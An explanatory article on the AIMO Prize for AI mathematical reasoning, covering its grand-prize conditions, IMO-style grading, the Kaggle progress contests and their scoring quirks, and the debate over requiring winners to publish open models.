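# The AIMO Grand Prize: Its Conditions, Its Grading and the Requirement to Share the Model

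## What the grand prize requires and how a winner would be judged

The Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize is a $10 million fund to encourage the open development of AI models that can reason mathematically. The London trading firm XTX Markets launched it on 27 November 2023. The grand prize of $5 million is for a publicly shared model that performs at the level of a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Up to $5 million more goes to progress prizes, which are smaller awards for milestones towards that goal.

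The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, and each country sends a team of up to six. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours. Contestants may bring only writing and drawing instruments, and they write full solutions by hand. Markers give each solution a whole number of points from zero to seven, so a perfect score is 42. About half the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold.

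The lowest score that earns gold changes from year to year. It was 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) include one student who scored exactly 29, with four complete solutions, no points on the third problem and one point on the sixth, so he would have won silver with one point less.

XTX Markets, which makes its price forecasts with machine learning, was the IMO's principal sponsor in 2019, 2024 and 2025. At the prize's launch, XTX Markets (2023) announced the sums and the goal, promised rules and entry criteria "in due course", and said that an advisory committee would design the prizes. Opdyke's *Loh Appointed to Advisory Committee of $10M AIMO Prize* reported that the first five members joined in February 2024: the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, the former US team coach Po-Shen Loh, the AI researcher Dan Roberts and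 the former IMO president Geoff Smith. AIMO Prize's *Updates* named five more that spring, including the mathematician Kevin Buzzard and Leo de Moura, who created the proof-checking language Lean. The fund has since grown, drawing more than 4,000 teams and paying out over $2.5 million in 2026, according to NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026).

The conditions for the grand prize come down to three short "design principles" in AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*:

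- A model must take in the problems in the same format as human contestants, and must write solutions that an expert panel can read and grade by standard Olympiad criteria.
- It must perform at a standard equivalent to an IMO gold medal in a competition that AIMO has approved.
- Participants must have followed AIMO's "public sharing protocol" by the time AIMO awards the prize.

AIMO presents these as initial proposals, and nearly every phrase in them leaves something to settle.

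### Solutions that people can mark

The first principle requires both the problems and the proofs to be in ordinary language. Nobody turns the problems into code for the model, and a proof that only a computer can follow does not count. This choice mattered to users of Lean, in which a computer can check a proof step by step. Renshaw, Topaz and colleagues (2023) began examining the announcement in detail within hours in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server. Jason Rute, who works on machine theorem proving, thought that a winning system might still do much of its reasoning formally, as long as it wrote the result up for people.

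"Standard Olympiad criteria" has a fairly definite meaning at the IMO. A jury of the team leaders and a chair approves a marking scheme for each problem. A contestant's leader and deputy leader assess the script against the scheme, and coordinators, who are markers provided by the host, do the same independently. Two coordinators then meet with the country's representatives to agree on a score. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the jury.

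Small omissions can lose points. Joseph Myers, who had briefly discussed the prize with XTX Markets some weeks before the launch, gave examples in Renshaw and colleagues' thread, including a geometry problem from IMO 2002. Contestants had to identify a point as a triangle's incentre (the centre of the circle that touches all three sides from inside). Those who did not explain why it was not an excentre, the centre of a similar circle outside the triangle, could lose a point. A model that gets the mathematics right but skips such remarks can therefore score below a cutoff.

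An AI model has no country and no team leader, so the leader's half of the IMO's procedure has no counterpart. AIMO could let its panel mark alone or let entrants argue for their scripts as leaders do, and either would fit the principle. *About the Prize* also doesn't identify the panel. AIMO Prize runs separately from the IMO and only "aims to collaborate" with IMO members and Olympiad competitors in making awards. Buzzard, who was not yet an adviser, guessed in the thread that XTX Markets would probably persuade the IMO's organisers to mark a couple of computer entries.

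### How long a solution may be

The IMO's regulations set no page limit, and they hardly need one because contestants write by hand and have only four and a half hours. A model has no such constraint, a problem Miroslav Olšák raised on the day of the launch. He wrote that under standard IMO rules, markers should accept a correct solution of any length, and that he could not see what AIMO would do about very long calculations.

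David Renshaw replied that a human grader would not accept an enormous proof. Olšák was fairly confident that IMO graders would accept one. He thought it reasonable for AIMO to make an exception, but said it would be fair to define "enormous". The next day Myers proposed a length limit so that coordinators would not have to read claimed proofs of 1,000 pages. He thought such proofs had a legitimate place in mathematics but not in solving IMO problems, since no contestant could write one in the time allowed.

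Olšák and Myers both accepted a limit and disagreed only about the tedious checking that fell within it. Olšák said he would not be much motivated to check 20 pages of geometry calculations that were probably correct. Myers answered that human contestants occasionally hand in 20 pages of algebra, that coordinators have to read them "even if boring", and that AIMO could pay its markers for the work. Markers may also use computer algebra to check solutions.

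Geometry came up because some of its problems can be solved mechanically. A solver can give the points coordinates, rewrite the problem's conditions as polynomial equations, and have a program compute a Gröbner basis, a rearranged set of equations that the program uses to check whether the desired equation follows. The output may be correct but very hard to read. Myers doubted that this method would help a model much. It works when all the conditions are equations, but a large share of IMO geometry problems also depend on position, such as whether a line bisects an angle from inside or outside. Those conditions involve inequalities, for which the general methods are much slower. A page limit would therefore matter for some geometry problems and perhaps for little else, but someone still has to choose the limit. AIMO's principles contain only the words "human readable" on this point, and a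 300-page calculation in plain English might well meet that requirement.

### What counts as gold standard

AIMO decides which contests count as an "AIMO approved competition" and gives no criteria for approval. A gold-level score on an IMO paper, even one given by official IMO markers, therefore does not win the grand prize unless AIMO has approved the competition in which it was earned.

AIMO approval alone does not show that a competition tests for gold-medal ability. AIMO Prize's *$10 million Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize appoints further advisory committee members* (2024) called the opening progress prize, which ran on the machine-learning contest site Kaggle, the "first AIMO approved competition". Yet AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize* (2024) placed that contest's problems below IMO difficulty, so a model could have solved them all without showing that it deserved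 an IMO gold medal. In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest much closer to the grand prize's description, with six IMO-style problems and expert grading of proofs. It admitted only entries built on a few fully open models, whose developers have released the training data and code along with the parameters.

Even with the right sort of problems, no fixed score is "equivalent to a gold medal", because the IMO's jury chooses the medal boundaries after the marking, from that year's scores. Myers (2026) explains in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* that the regulations fix only the rough proportions of medals. Since 2015, jury members have voted on charts of medal counts without seeing which scores those counts correspond to, which is meant to keep self-interest out of the decision. Myers tested a range of formulas against the jury's choices since 1986, and none reproduced every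 decision. The jury gave gold to 72 of 630 contestants in 2025, about one in nine, and to 55 of 666 in 2026, about one in twelve.

If AIMO's contest used the actual IMO papers, it could use that year's gold cutoff. A contest with new problems and no human contestants would have no such cutoff, and applying the IMO's proportions would give gold to a twelfth of the machines however badly they all did. AIMO would have to set a score in advance or have people try the problems first. The choice could decide whether the prize is won, since a total of 30 was enough for gold in 2026 but five points short in 2025.

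### Time, computing power and attempts

AIMO's principles adopt the form of the IMO's problems but not its exam conditions. They include no rules on time, hardware, internet access or the number of attempts. Rute asked on the first day how many resources an entrant could use. AIMO sets limits for each of its Kaggle contests, but they apply only to that contest.

The number of attempts is harder to judge. A student hands in one script, while a model can write a thousand attempts at a problem, compare them and submit the best. This looks a lot like a student's rough work if the program chooses the best attempt, but if a person chooses it, some of the credit belongs to that person. A contest that let a team submit several scripts and counted the highest mark would be much easier than the IMO.

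The IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal separate from AIMO, is more definite on most of this. It also requires an AI that can win gold, but it uses no human markers. The model receives each problem written in Lean and must return a proof in Lean. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, must verify the proof within ten minutes, about the time a human judge spends on a script. The model gets the same four and a half hours per paper as a contestant, with no internet access and no other limit on computing power. Its makers must release it as open source before the first day of the IMO, in a form that others can easily reproduce. These rules were also preliminary.

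The Grand Challenge gives no partial credit, which can make the cutoff harder for a model to reach than for a student. Each problem earns seven points or none, so a model can score 28 or 35 but nothing in between. A student could reach the 2026 cutoff of 29 with four complete solutions and one point on another problem. A model would have needed five complete solutions, the same number as in 2025.

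Machine checking prevents disputes about marking, and the ten-minute rule limits the length of proofs, but some problems are hard to state formally. Buzzard observed in Renshaw and colleagues' thread that two of the three problems on the first day of IMO 2023 asked contestants to determine a set, and said he had never worked out how to formalize such a question. A program can answer "find all numbers with this property" with "the set of all numbers with this property", which is true but useless. Olšák suggested having a person check the answer and a computer check the proof, or listing for each problem the operations that an answer may use. Buzzard thought it simpler to ask for a solution in natural language, as AIMO does.

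| | Students at the IMO | IMO Grand Challenge (proposed) | AIMO's design principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems and solutions | Ordinary language | Lean | Ordinary language |
| Marking | Coordinators and team leaders | Lean's kernel | An expert panel, with no named members |
| Partial credit | Yes | No | Yes, if "Olympiad criteria" means the IMO's |
| Gold standard | That year's cutoff | That year's cutoff | "Equivalent" to gold, with no score |
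| Time | 4.5 hours per paper | 4.5 hours per paper | No rule |
| Computing power | None | Unlimited | No rule |
| Length of solution | No page limit | Checkable in ten minutes | "Human readable" |
| Release of the model | Not applicable | Before the first day | By the time of the award |

### When the model has to be public

AIMO's own texts differ on only one point, which is when the model must be released. At the launch, XTX Markets offered the grand prize to "the first publicly-shared AI model to enter" an approved competition and reach gold standard. By 2 April 2024, XTX Markets (2024) had dropped the mention of sharing from that sentence and promised the money to "the first AI model that competes" and performs at gold level. *About the Prize* has similar wording and mentions the duty to share only in the third principle.

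Suppose a company enters a private model in October, learns in November that it reached gold standard, and publishes it in December, before AIMO pays anyone. The launch sentence, read literally, excludes the company because its model was not public at entry, but the company has met the third principle's deadline. Under the strict reading, a company must give away a valuable model for a chance at the prize, and a rival can download it, improve it a little and enter the same contest. The lenient reading lets a company keep its model private if it loses.

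Loose drafting explains the difference in wording better than a change of policy does. On the day of the launch, Rute was already asking what the "public sharing protocol" was, so AIMO was using that term alongside the strict sentence from the beginning. AIMO Prize also used the strict wording again later in the spring of 2024, when it announced its enlarged committee and said the prize was for the first "publicly shared AI model to enter". Of these texts, only the third principle specifies when the model must be shared, so release after the contest is probably acceptable, though an entrant with $5 million at stake would want written confirmation.

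*About the Prize* names the protocol that covers what a winner has to publish but does not set out its terms. The closest thing to a definition is the condition that AIMO Prize attached to the first progress prize, which required open publication of the team's code, methodology, data and model parameters. That list does not settle what happens when a team starts from somebody else's published model, since the team can release its own data but not training data that the original developer has not released.

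AIMO published a set of frequently asked questions, which answered queries sent in during the first few weeks and had reached version 1.6 by 29 February 2024. AIMO warned at the start of the document that most of the answers were "likely to be provisional", so entrants could not rely on them heavily. The 2024 progress prize page directs readers to an email list for further information about the grand prize.

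## How the Kaggle contests limit hardware and answers

AIMO has run three main progress-prize contests on Kaggle: AIMO1 in 2024, AIMO2 in 2024–25 and AIMO3 in 2025–26. All three work in much the same way. A team submits a program together with the parameters of its AI model. Kaggle runs the program on its own machines, with no internet access, on problems that the team has never seen. The program returns a whole number for each problem. Nobody reads the reasoning, and Kaggle's software awards a point only if the number is correct.

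Each contest has ten published example problems and two hidden sets of 50. During the contest, the public leaderboard shows how entries score on one hidden set, so teams can see whether a change has helped. The private leaderboard ranks entries on the other set and decides the winners. The two leaderboards can differ a good deal. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes a team that was disheartened by its public scores in the last days of AIMO2 and then came first on the private problems.

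| | AIMO1 | AIMO2 | AIMO3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem level | US contests below the IMO | National Olympiad | National Olympiad to IMO |
| Answers | 0 to 999 | 0 to 999 | 0 to 99,999 |
| Processors (GPUs) | One P100 or two T4s | Four L4s | One H100 |
| Time for 50 problems | 9 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Internet access | None | None | None |
| Prize pot | $1.048 million | $2.1 million | $2.2 million |
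| First prize | $131,072 | $262,144 | About $262,000 |
| Best private score | 29 (Numina) | 34 (NVIDIA) | Below 47 |

The problems became harder as the hardware improved. AIhub, a news site on AI research, compared AIMO1's problems to the AMC 12 and AIME, two exams used to select the US team. For the second contest, AIMO promised "AI hard" problems that could not be solved by brute-force calculation or guesswork, according to the announcement that Rute (2024) shared with the Lean community in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*. AIMO3's problems ranged from national Olympiad to IMO level and were all new, according to *SOTAのさらに先へ*, a talk by Yoshihara (2026), a participant from the Japanese company Sakana AI.

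The answer format changed too. The participant ironbar writes in *Data Understanding* that AIMO1 asked for each answer modulo 1,000 (the remainder after division by 1,000). A blind guess therefore had a one in 1,000 chance of being right, compared with one in 100,000 under AIMO3's wider range.

The machines are offline, so an entry cannot send problems to a commercial service such as ChatGPT. Teams instead start from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and usually train them further. Many AIMO3 entrants used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

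The AIMO2 winners published the same kinds of material that AIMO1 had required of its prizewinners. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) released their code, their models and a dataset of 540,000 problems with 3.2 million worked solutions, under a licence that permits commercial use. After AIMO3, Sakana AI's team published its retrained version of gpt-oss-120b and the examples used to retrain it.

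### The money for 47 out of 50

No contest winner has yet received most of the pot. In AIMO1, XTX Markets set aside $253,952 for the top five teams on the private leaderboard. The remaining $794,000 or so was for the first team to score at least 47 out of 50 on both leaderboards, and would roll over to the next year if nobody did. Numina scored 29, so it received only $131,072, as ANP Persportaal's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* reported. NVIDIA's score of 34 in AIMO2 also fell far short. Newspapers sometimes misreport this. Toulon, in *Finance's biggest UK taxpayer has a $10m math problem*, writes that Numina won the entire first pot and NVIDIA the entire second, which is eight times what each team won.

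AIMO3 came closer. Nakago (2026), another member of the Sakana AI team, reports in the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* that the prize for scoring 47/50 was $1.5 million and that nobody reached that score. Nitarach (2026) gives 46 as the top leaderboard score in *Model Capability Dominates*. That paper was written in April, around the contest's deadline, so 46 is probably a public score, and the winning private score may be different. The unclaimed prize is hard to reconcile with NII's figure of more than $2.5 million awarded in 2026, which exceeds the contest's total prize pool. NII may have counted money on offer or added other prizes.

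The 47/50 rule is stricter than it looks. An entry with a 0.94 chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, averages exactly 47 correct answers, but its chance of scoring at least 47 on one set of problems is about 65%. AIMO1 and AIMO2 required that score on both sets, and the chance of that is only 42%. An entry with a 0.88 chance on each problem averages 44. It reaches 47 on one set about 13% of the time and on both about 2% of the time. Lowering the average score by three points therefore reduces the chance of winning the money by a factor of more than 20.

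Real problems vary in difficulty. An entry that always solves the same 45 problems and always fails the other five has no chance, even though it averages more than 44.

### Why erratic entries did well

The double threshold makes a lucky win unlikely, but the ordinary prizes depend on a single ranking, where luck matters a great deal. Nakago found that the team rankings changed sharply when the final AIMO3 results came out, and that the best-scoring program participants had shared publicly was also very erratic.

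He blames the time limit. The program has five hours for 50 problems, or six minutes each, while a student at the IMO has an average of 90 minutes per problem. It receives the problems one at a time, in random order, and must answer each before seeing the next. If it spends long on a hard problem early on, it may have to rush easy ones later. A program that divides the time evenly gets steady scores, while one that relies on finishing some problems quickly has a lower average score but occasionally does very well.

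Nitarach submitted the same program 21 times and scored between 34 and 42, with a mean of 39.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7. If such scores follow a bell curve, this program would reach 45 about once in 2,500 runs. A worse but more erratic program, with a mean of 38 and a standard deviation of 3, would reach 45 about once in 100 runs. Among thousands of teams, a few with erratic programs will probably score unusually high by chance and finish ahead of teams with better programs.

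AIMO3 had a partial remedy. Yoshihara explains that Kaggle ran each submission twice and averaged the scores. This makes flukes rarer, but in the example above the erratic program would still be more likely than the other program to reach 45.

Repeated submissions distort the public leaderboard in a similar way. Nitarach estimated that his program had a 5.6% chance of scoring at least 42 on any one run. With 42 submissions, he had about a 91% chance of reaching that score at least once. A team's best public score may therefore be several points above its program's usual score. Nitarach advised treating each submission as a lottery ticket and resubmitting the program unchanged.

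Nakago would rather change the contest. He suggests showing the program all the problems at the start, so that it can plan its time, or letting it give several answers with a confidence level for each. He concedes that the second idea would complicate the scoring and might help teams extract the hidden answers by trial and error.

### What the hardware limit costs

In 2025 AIMO and OpenAI tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's closed model o3, on the 50 problems from AIMO2's public leaderboard. It scored 43, 46 and 47 at three increasing levels of computing power. AIMO also reran the top two open entries on eight H100 GPUs, which are much faster than the four L4s that Kaggle had provided. Both entries scored 35, up from 33 and 34 on Kaggle's machines.

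Faster hardware raised these two programs' scores by a point or two, which could be chance, given how much Nitarach's scores varied from run to run. It closed very little of the gap to o3-preview, which was eight points ahead even at its lowest setting. The L4s were evidently not what kept these finished programs from scoring in the forties.

The experiment can't show how well the teams would have done if they had expected eight H100s from the beginning. They had chosen their models, and the number and length of attempts, to suit four L4s and a five-hour limit. With better machines they could have picked a larger model and trained it differently. The comparison also wasn't quite even because the open teams had spent months tuning their programs against scores on these same 50 problems.

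AIMO3 is better evidence about the choice of model, because Nitarach ran several on the same H100. His main program used gpt-oss-120b, whose parameters took up about 75 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. After setting aside 15 minutes for start-up and delays, he had 342 seconds per problem. The program made eight attempts at each problem in parallel, could write and run Python code in each one, and stopped early if four attempts agreed on an answer. Otherwise it took a vote that gave more weight to attempts in which the model was more confident.

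He then tried to improve the voting by giving the eight attempts different instructions, such as starting with small cases or working backwards from the conditions, in the hope that they would make different mistakes. Three such mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38, about the same as the original's average of 39.3. When he told all eight attempts to write code first, they scored 41, but two repeat runs scored 38 and 34.

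Changing the model made a much bigger difference. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, also with eight attempts, averaged 31 over three runs. Giving it 32 attempts lowered the score to 26, because each attempt then had less time. Nitarach ran most variations only once, so he could easily have missed a real improvement of a point or two, but a difference of eight points is much less likely to be due to luck.

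His explanation for why the mixtures failed is less convincing. Voting works best when the attempts fail independently. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, for instance, eight attempts are only as useful as about 2.6 independent ones. Nitarach argues that his attempts were already independent enough, and offers 19 estimates of the correlation, all negative. But he applies his formula to one problem at a time, and used that way it always gives −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of attempts, whatever the votes were. That is −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, exactly the values he reports. The scores still show that the mixtures didn't help much, but these estimates can't explain why.

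There was also room for improvement without a better model. In an analysis by the contest's hosts, which Nitarach cites, at least one of 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b was right on about 45.5 of the 50 private problems. With 100 attempts, the figure was about 49. The model could often find the right answer, but the program had to pick it out from the wrong ones, and a vote fails whenever a wrong answer is more common. The AIMO2 winners had trained a model to compare solutions and choose the most promising. Their method beat simple voting, but it takes extra time, and there is none to spare in a five-hour contest.

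These results suggest that the hardware limit matters mainly because it restricts how large a model a team can run and how many attempts the team can compare. Clever instructions can do little to make up for a smaller model or fewer attempts.

### Why correct answers do not establish gold standard

A geometry problem from AIMO2's published examples shows how little an answer can reveal. It starts with a triangle whose sides are BC = 108, CA = 126 and AB = 39, then constructs several more points. The task is to find the length of a segment BE as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and the program must return m + n. BE is 702/49, so the answer is 751.

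*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) includes a short program that solves this problem for other side lengths as well. It calculates BE as a decimal, tries every denominator below 1,000 and keeps the fraction that fits best. This is enough to get the correct answer, 751. At the IMO, a contestant who found 14.32653 and said it "must be" 702/49 would not have proved anything about the exact length. Kaggle's software gives one point for the correct answer, whether it comes from a guess or a full proof.

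Proof is most of the work at an Olympiad, and many IMO problems have no answer to find because they ask contestants to prove a given statement. A contest that marks only numerical answers has to leave these problems out or rewrite them. It also can't give partial credit, which often decides who gets a medal at an Olympiad.

Nakago describes AIMO3's problems as easy to guess and hard to verify. A model can find a pattern in the first few cases and extend it correctly without proving that it holds. AIMO3's wider range of answers makes blind guesses very unlikely to be right, but it doesn't prevent guesses based on patterns.

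Štefánik and colleagues are also concerned that a model may reach a correct answer by a method that wouldn't work again. They plan to change the numbers or other details in problems a model has solved and test whether it can still solve them. In early tests, such changes misled even strong models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro. A model that fails the altered version may have solved the original with a shortcut, which its score on the original wouldn't show.

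Doing well on answers and doing well on proofs don't always go together, either. Nitarach notes that Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B-A3B, an open model whose developers claimed gold-medal performance on the 2025 IMO, did worse than gpt-oss-120b when the hosts tested them on AIMO3's problems, both with one attempt and with 100. The developers may have relied on a more elaborate set-up than the hosts used. Still, an AIMO3 score is a poor guide to the points a model would earn at the IMO.

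### Proof grading in 2026

AIMO moved towards the IMO's format in June 2026 with its contest of six IMO-style problems, in which experts graded the proofs. AIMO Prize also invited the public to discuss the models' solutions online during the contest. Entrants could build only on three families of fully open models: OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle; SmolLM, from Hugging Face; and Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions. This ruled out gpt-oss-120b, the model behind much of the progress in AIMO3, because OpenAI has not published its training data.

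The proof format also rules out majority voting, the usual way of choosing an answer. A program can count how many of its attempts reached the same number, but two correct proofs of the same theorem may share hardly a sentence, so it has to judge the proofs themselves. This can take a lot of computing power. The system that Moshkov, Ge and colleagues entered for IMO 2026 used a separate high-compute stage to select its final submissions (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026). With only six problems, one bad choice can lose seven of the 42 points, a sixth of the total, whereas a wrong answer in AIMO3 lost a fiftieth.

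AIMO has also awarded a ProofPilot Prize. NII names the winner as Yi-Chia Chen of Waseda University in Tokyo, who also won AIMO's MathCorpus Prize. ProofPilot may well be the June contest under another name. The name suits a trial of proof grading. NII listed Chen as a speaker at an event on 21 July, less than four weeks after news of the contest appeared, and six problems would not take long to mark. But NII does not connect the two, and ProofPilot could equally be a separate award. NII also gives no score for Chen's entry, so the prize is not evidence that a fully open model has reached gold standard.

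## The case for and against paying only for open models

AIMO pays nothing to a company that keeps its model private, however well the model does. Defenders of this rule argue that a published model is more useful to others than a score nobody can check. Critics doubt that the prize persuades anyone to publish work they would otherwise have kept private, and the rule shuts out many of the strongest models.

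### What other people can do with a published entry

When a company announces that a private model has solved several Olympiad problems, outsiders can mark the proofs but can't find out how many attempts the model made, whether a person chose the best one, or whether the model could do it again. If they have the program and its parameters, they can run the model themselves.

Simon Frieder, who manages AIMO, helped make one entry easy for the public to use during AIMO2. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad won the contest's Early Sharing Prize in December 2024 for a public program that scored 20 out of 50. Frieder wrote in Rute's thread that he had vetted the program and helped Murad set it up on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Anyone could try it there for a few dollars without writing code. Myers (2025) complained the next month that AI research was, if anything, becoming less open, with papers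 leaving out the code, data or even training details needed to reproduce their results.

Publication can also let later teams build on earlier work, as Murad's prize shows. To collect the first AIMO1 prize, Numina had to publish its code, which let a model write and run Python programs. In November 2024 Alibaba released QwQ, an open-weight reasoning model. The top score in AIMO2, which had been stuck at 10 for weeks, then jumped to 18 and later to 20. Rute looked at the program he expected to win the Early Sharing Prize and found that it ran QwQ and still contained Numina's Python code. But the instructions to the model never mentioned Python, so he couldn't tell whether Numina's code had any effect. Most of the improvement seems to have come from QwQ, which Alibaba had not trained for the contest.

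AIMO3 offers a clearer example of entrants benefiting from shared work. Nitarach built his program on one by another entrant, nihilistic neuralnet, and took one of his comparison scores from a third entrant's public notebook. He then published his code and his failed experiments, which saves other teams from repeating those experiments. But Kaggle users often share programs during a contest whether or not they expect to win, so AIMO's sharing rule may deserve little of the credit.

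Some published code is too messy to reuse. At the launch, Rute feared that so much money would produce a hodgepodge of a hundred models with special tricks for each type of problem. He vaguely remembered that this had happened with the Netflix Prize, an earlier contest to improve film recommendations. Renshaw replied that Netflix entrants had to beat each other, while AIMO's had a fixed target, and Rute came to agree. Renshaw's argument applies better to the grand prize than to the Kaggle contests, where teams compete for places and one more correct answer can be worth a lot of money.

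### Looking inside the models

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a separate contest in 2026, uses AIMO entries for research that outsiders can't do on a private model. Its contestants predict when a model's success will prove fragile.

In the task Štefánik and colleagues define, a contestant's program receives a problem, a model that has solved it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. The organisers have already run the model on many altered versions. If the model fails on most of them, the right label is "not robust"; otherwise it is "robust". They leave out unclear cases, such as problems the model solves only on some attempts. The program that labels the most cases correctly wins.

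The plan was to use 180 problems, 30 of them secret, and at least eight models. That gives about 1,200 examples to learn from and 240 for the final test. Contestants may use the model's parameters, the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. A commercial service that returns only text would not be enough for most methods that use this information.

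The organisers tried two simple methods on a model with eight billion parameters. One looked for signs of fragility in the model's activations at the end of the problem statement and was right 58% of the time. The other tracked the model's confidence as it reasoned and was right 69% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The tests were small, with spreads of 7.5 and 10 points respectively, so the first method may be barely better than guessing.

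This is a good argument for giving researchers access to the models, but a weaker one for making every winner publish. AIMO could lend private entries to approved researchers under a confidentiality agreement, and they could do much the same work. With published models, though, researchers need nobody's approval and can check each other's findings for years afterwards.

### Would anyone publish for the money?

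A company can sell access to a strong private model, so it has a reason to build one without a prize. It has much less reason to publish its training data and methods, because publishing them would help its competitors. On this view, AIMO should spend its money on openness, which the market doesn't pay for.

On the day of the launch, Rute raised a possible drawback in Renshaw and colleagues' thread. A company might reach IMO gold and publish in *Nature*, but be unable to claim the prize because its system relied on proprietary parts. Other teams would then rush to reproduce the result in public for the money. Rute conceded that this might be fine, since progress was what mattered, and Renshaw replied, "That sounds like a good outcome to me."

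Much of this has since happened. Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model, both private, reached gold standard at the 2025 IMO, and NVIDIA's open system followed in 2026. The prize money may not have been NVIDIA's motive, though. Its AIMO2 team directed all its prize money to the company's charitable foundation, and NVIDIA also described moving the team's improvements into its open-source libraries. NVIDIA sells the processors on which people run open models, so it has its own reasons to support those models.

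Rute's other worry was that teams would stop sharing partial results for fear that a rival would use them to win. He asked whether the field would lose models like Llemma, an open language model for mathematics released that autumn. Buzzard replied that current and former DeepMind employees had told him over the weekend that this withholding of results was already happening a lot. So AIMO didn't start the problem, but a large prize could still make it worse, particularly among academics who would otherwise have published early.

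The Early Sharing Prize is a sensible response, since it pays a team to reveal a good program while the contest is still running. But other entrants can then submit that program themselves. According to Rute, someone submitted AIMO1's shared program unchanged, got lucky and finished in the top five. That person declined the prize money, but AIMO can't count on everyone to do the same.

Both worries depend on the size of the prize. Rute thought that most AI labs would stay focused on larger goals because "$10M isn't that much money". If so, the prize won't make them either more secretive or more open. A company that expects to earn far more than $5 million from a private model would be foolish to give it away for the grand prize.

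The money can still attract people outside those companies. AIMO1 drew 1,161 teams, and ANP Persportaal reported that it was the first competition for 392 users, including 32 in the top 100. For a small team, even a progress prize could pay for months of work.

By December 2024, Rute wondered whether all the major progress in AIMO2 would come from large labs that released open models, with entrants making "small but creative adjustments" to fit them into the contest. AIMO made it easier for entrants to rely on these labs by approving new models case by case after the original cutoff date. When it approved DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, the top public score rose from 25 to 27. Nitarach's AIMO3 results fit this pattern, since he used gpt-oss-120b exactly as OpenAI had released it.

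The objection is too strong if it means that entrants add nothing. The two leading AIMO2 entries finished with public scores of 33 and 34, well above the 27 reached after DeepSeek-R1 was approved, and NVIDIA's team had trained its own models. But a better starting model can hide how much a team has contributed. AIMO Prize limited its June 2026 contest to fully open models, which makes each team's contribution easier to see because everyone starts from roughly the same place.

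There is also a general safety objection to open weights. A developer can't recall a model once other people have copied its parameters, even if someone later finds a dangerous use for it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Nobody raised this objection in the Lean community's discussions of AIMO's launch in 2023 or of AIMO2 a year later. The objection has little force against most entries so far, which add mathematical training to models that anyone could already download. It would matter more if the grand prize led a company to publish a much more capable model that it had meant to keep private.

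### How open a model has to be

An "open" model may be open-weight or fully open, and the difference affects what an outsider can check.

| What the developers publish | What an outsider can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | Run the model, study its activations and train it further | Whether it saw the test problems in training |
| Parameters, plus the data and code from the team's own training | Also repeat that training and search its data for test problems | What the starting model learned from |
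| Data and code from every stage of training | Also search all the data and, with enough computing power, retrain the model from scratch | Very little, if the release is complete |

The Hacker News commenter oscarmoxon says published parameters are like a compiled program, which people can run and compare with other versions but can't rebuild from its source. The usual reply is that developers who improve a model also start from its parameters, so anyone who has them can modify the model in much the same way its makers do. The EU's AI Act similarly treats a freely licensed model as highly transparent if the developer has published its parameters and information about its architecture and use.

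Each side is right for a different purpose. A team that wants to improve a model for the next contest can do a lot with its parameters alone, but a researcher who suspects that the model memorised its answers needs the training data. One method planned for the Interpretability Challenge estimates how much a model relies on memorised training examples, which is hard to do without knowing the examples.

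Intermediate versions of a model are useful as well, because the finished parameters alone don't show how its skills developed. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, describes researchers who tested versions saved at different points in OLMo's training. They could see when its mathematical skills appeared and how those skills changed after the short final phase that teaches a model to follow instructions.

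Full openness is hard to achieve even for developers who want it. *FM-Pochi-32B*, a proof-writing model released in 2026, was described as "fully open-source". Its developers started from OLMo 3.1 and replaced its tokenizer, which splits text into small units called tokens, with DeepSeek's. This let them train the model to match the probabilities that DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave to every possible next token. An outsider can search OLMo's original training data for Olympiad problems, but much of FM-Pochi's ability to write proofs came from DeepSeek's model, which is not in any of the three families that AIMO accepted as fully open.

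When a model's training data isn't public, its training dates can sometimes show that it hadn't seen the test problems. FM-Pochi's developers finished training every version before the 2026 IMO began, so the model can't have seen that year's problems. Former IMO contestants marked its proofs and gave it 21 points, with three of the six problems solved. That was enough for bronze, but eight points below gold. The IMO Grand Challenge requires developers to release a model before the first day of the IMO, which would let anyone confirm that training ended before the contest.

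The gap between FM-Pochi and gold-level performance doesn't show how much strict openness lowers performance, because the models also differ in size. FM-Pochi has 32 billion parameters, while the open-weight models that Moshkov and colleagues used for NVIDIA's gold-level system have 550 billion each. Still, a contest that requires full openness gives entrants fewer and mostly weaker models to build on.

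AIMO1's publication rule matches the middle row of the table if the team began with someone else's model. This would be a reasonable compromise for the grand prize, because it would let outsiders repeat whatever the winner had added without making the winner responsible for data it never had.

### How other contests treat private models

ARC Prize, which offered $2 million in 2026 for progress on puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, is stricter than AIMO about when entrants must share their work. Since 2025, it has required them to make their solutions open source before they receive their official scores on the private problems. Entrants must license their own code and methods for anyone to use freely, but other people's code in their solutions needs only a licence that allows public sharing.

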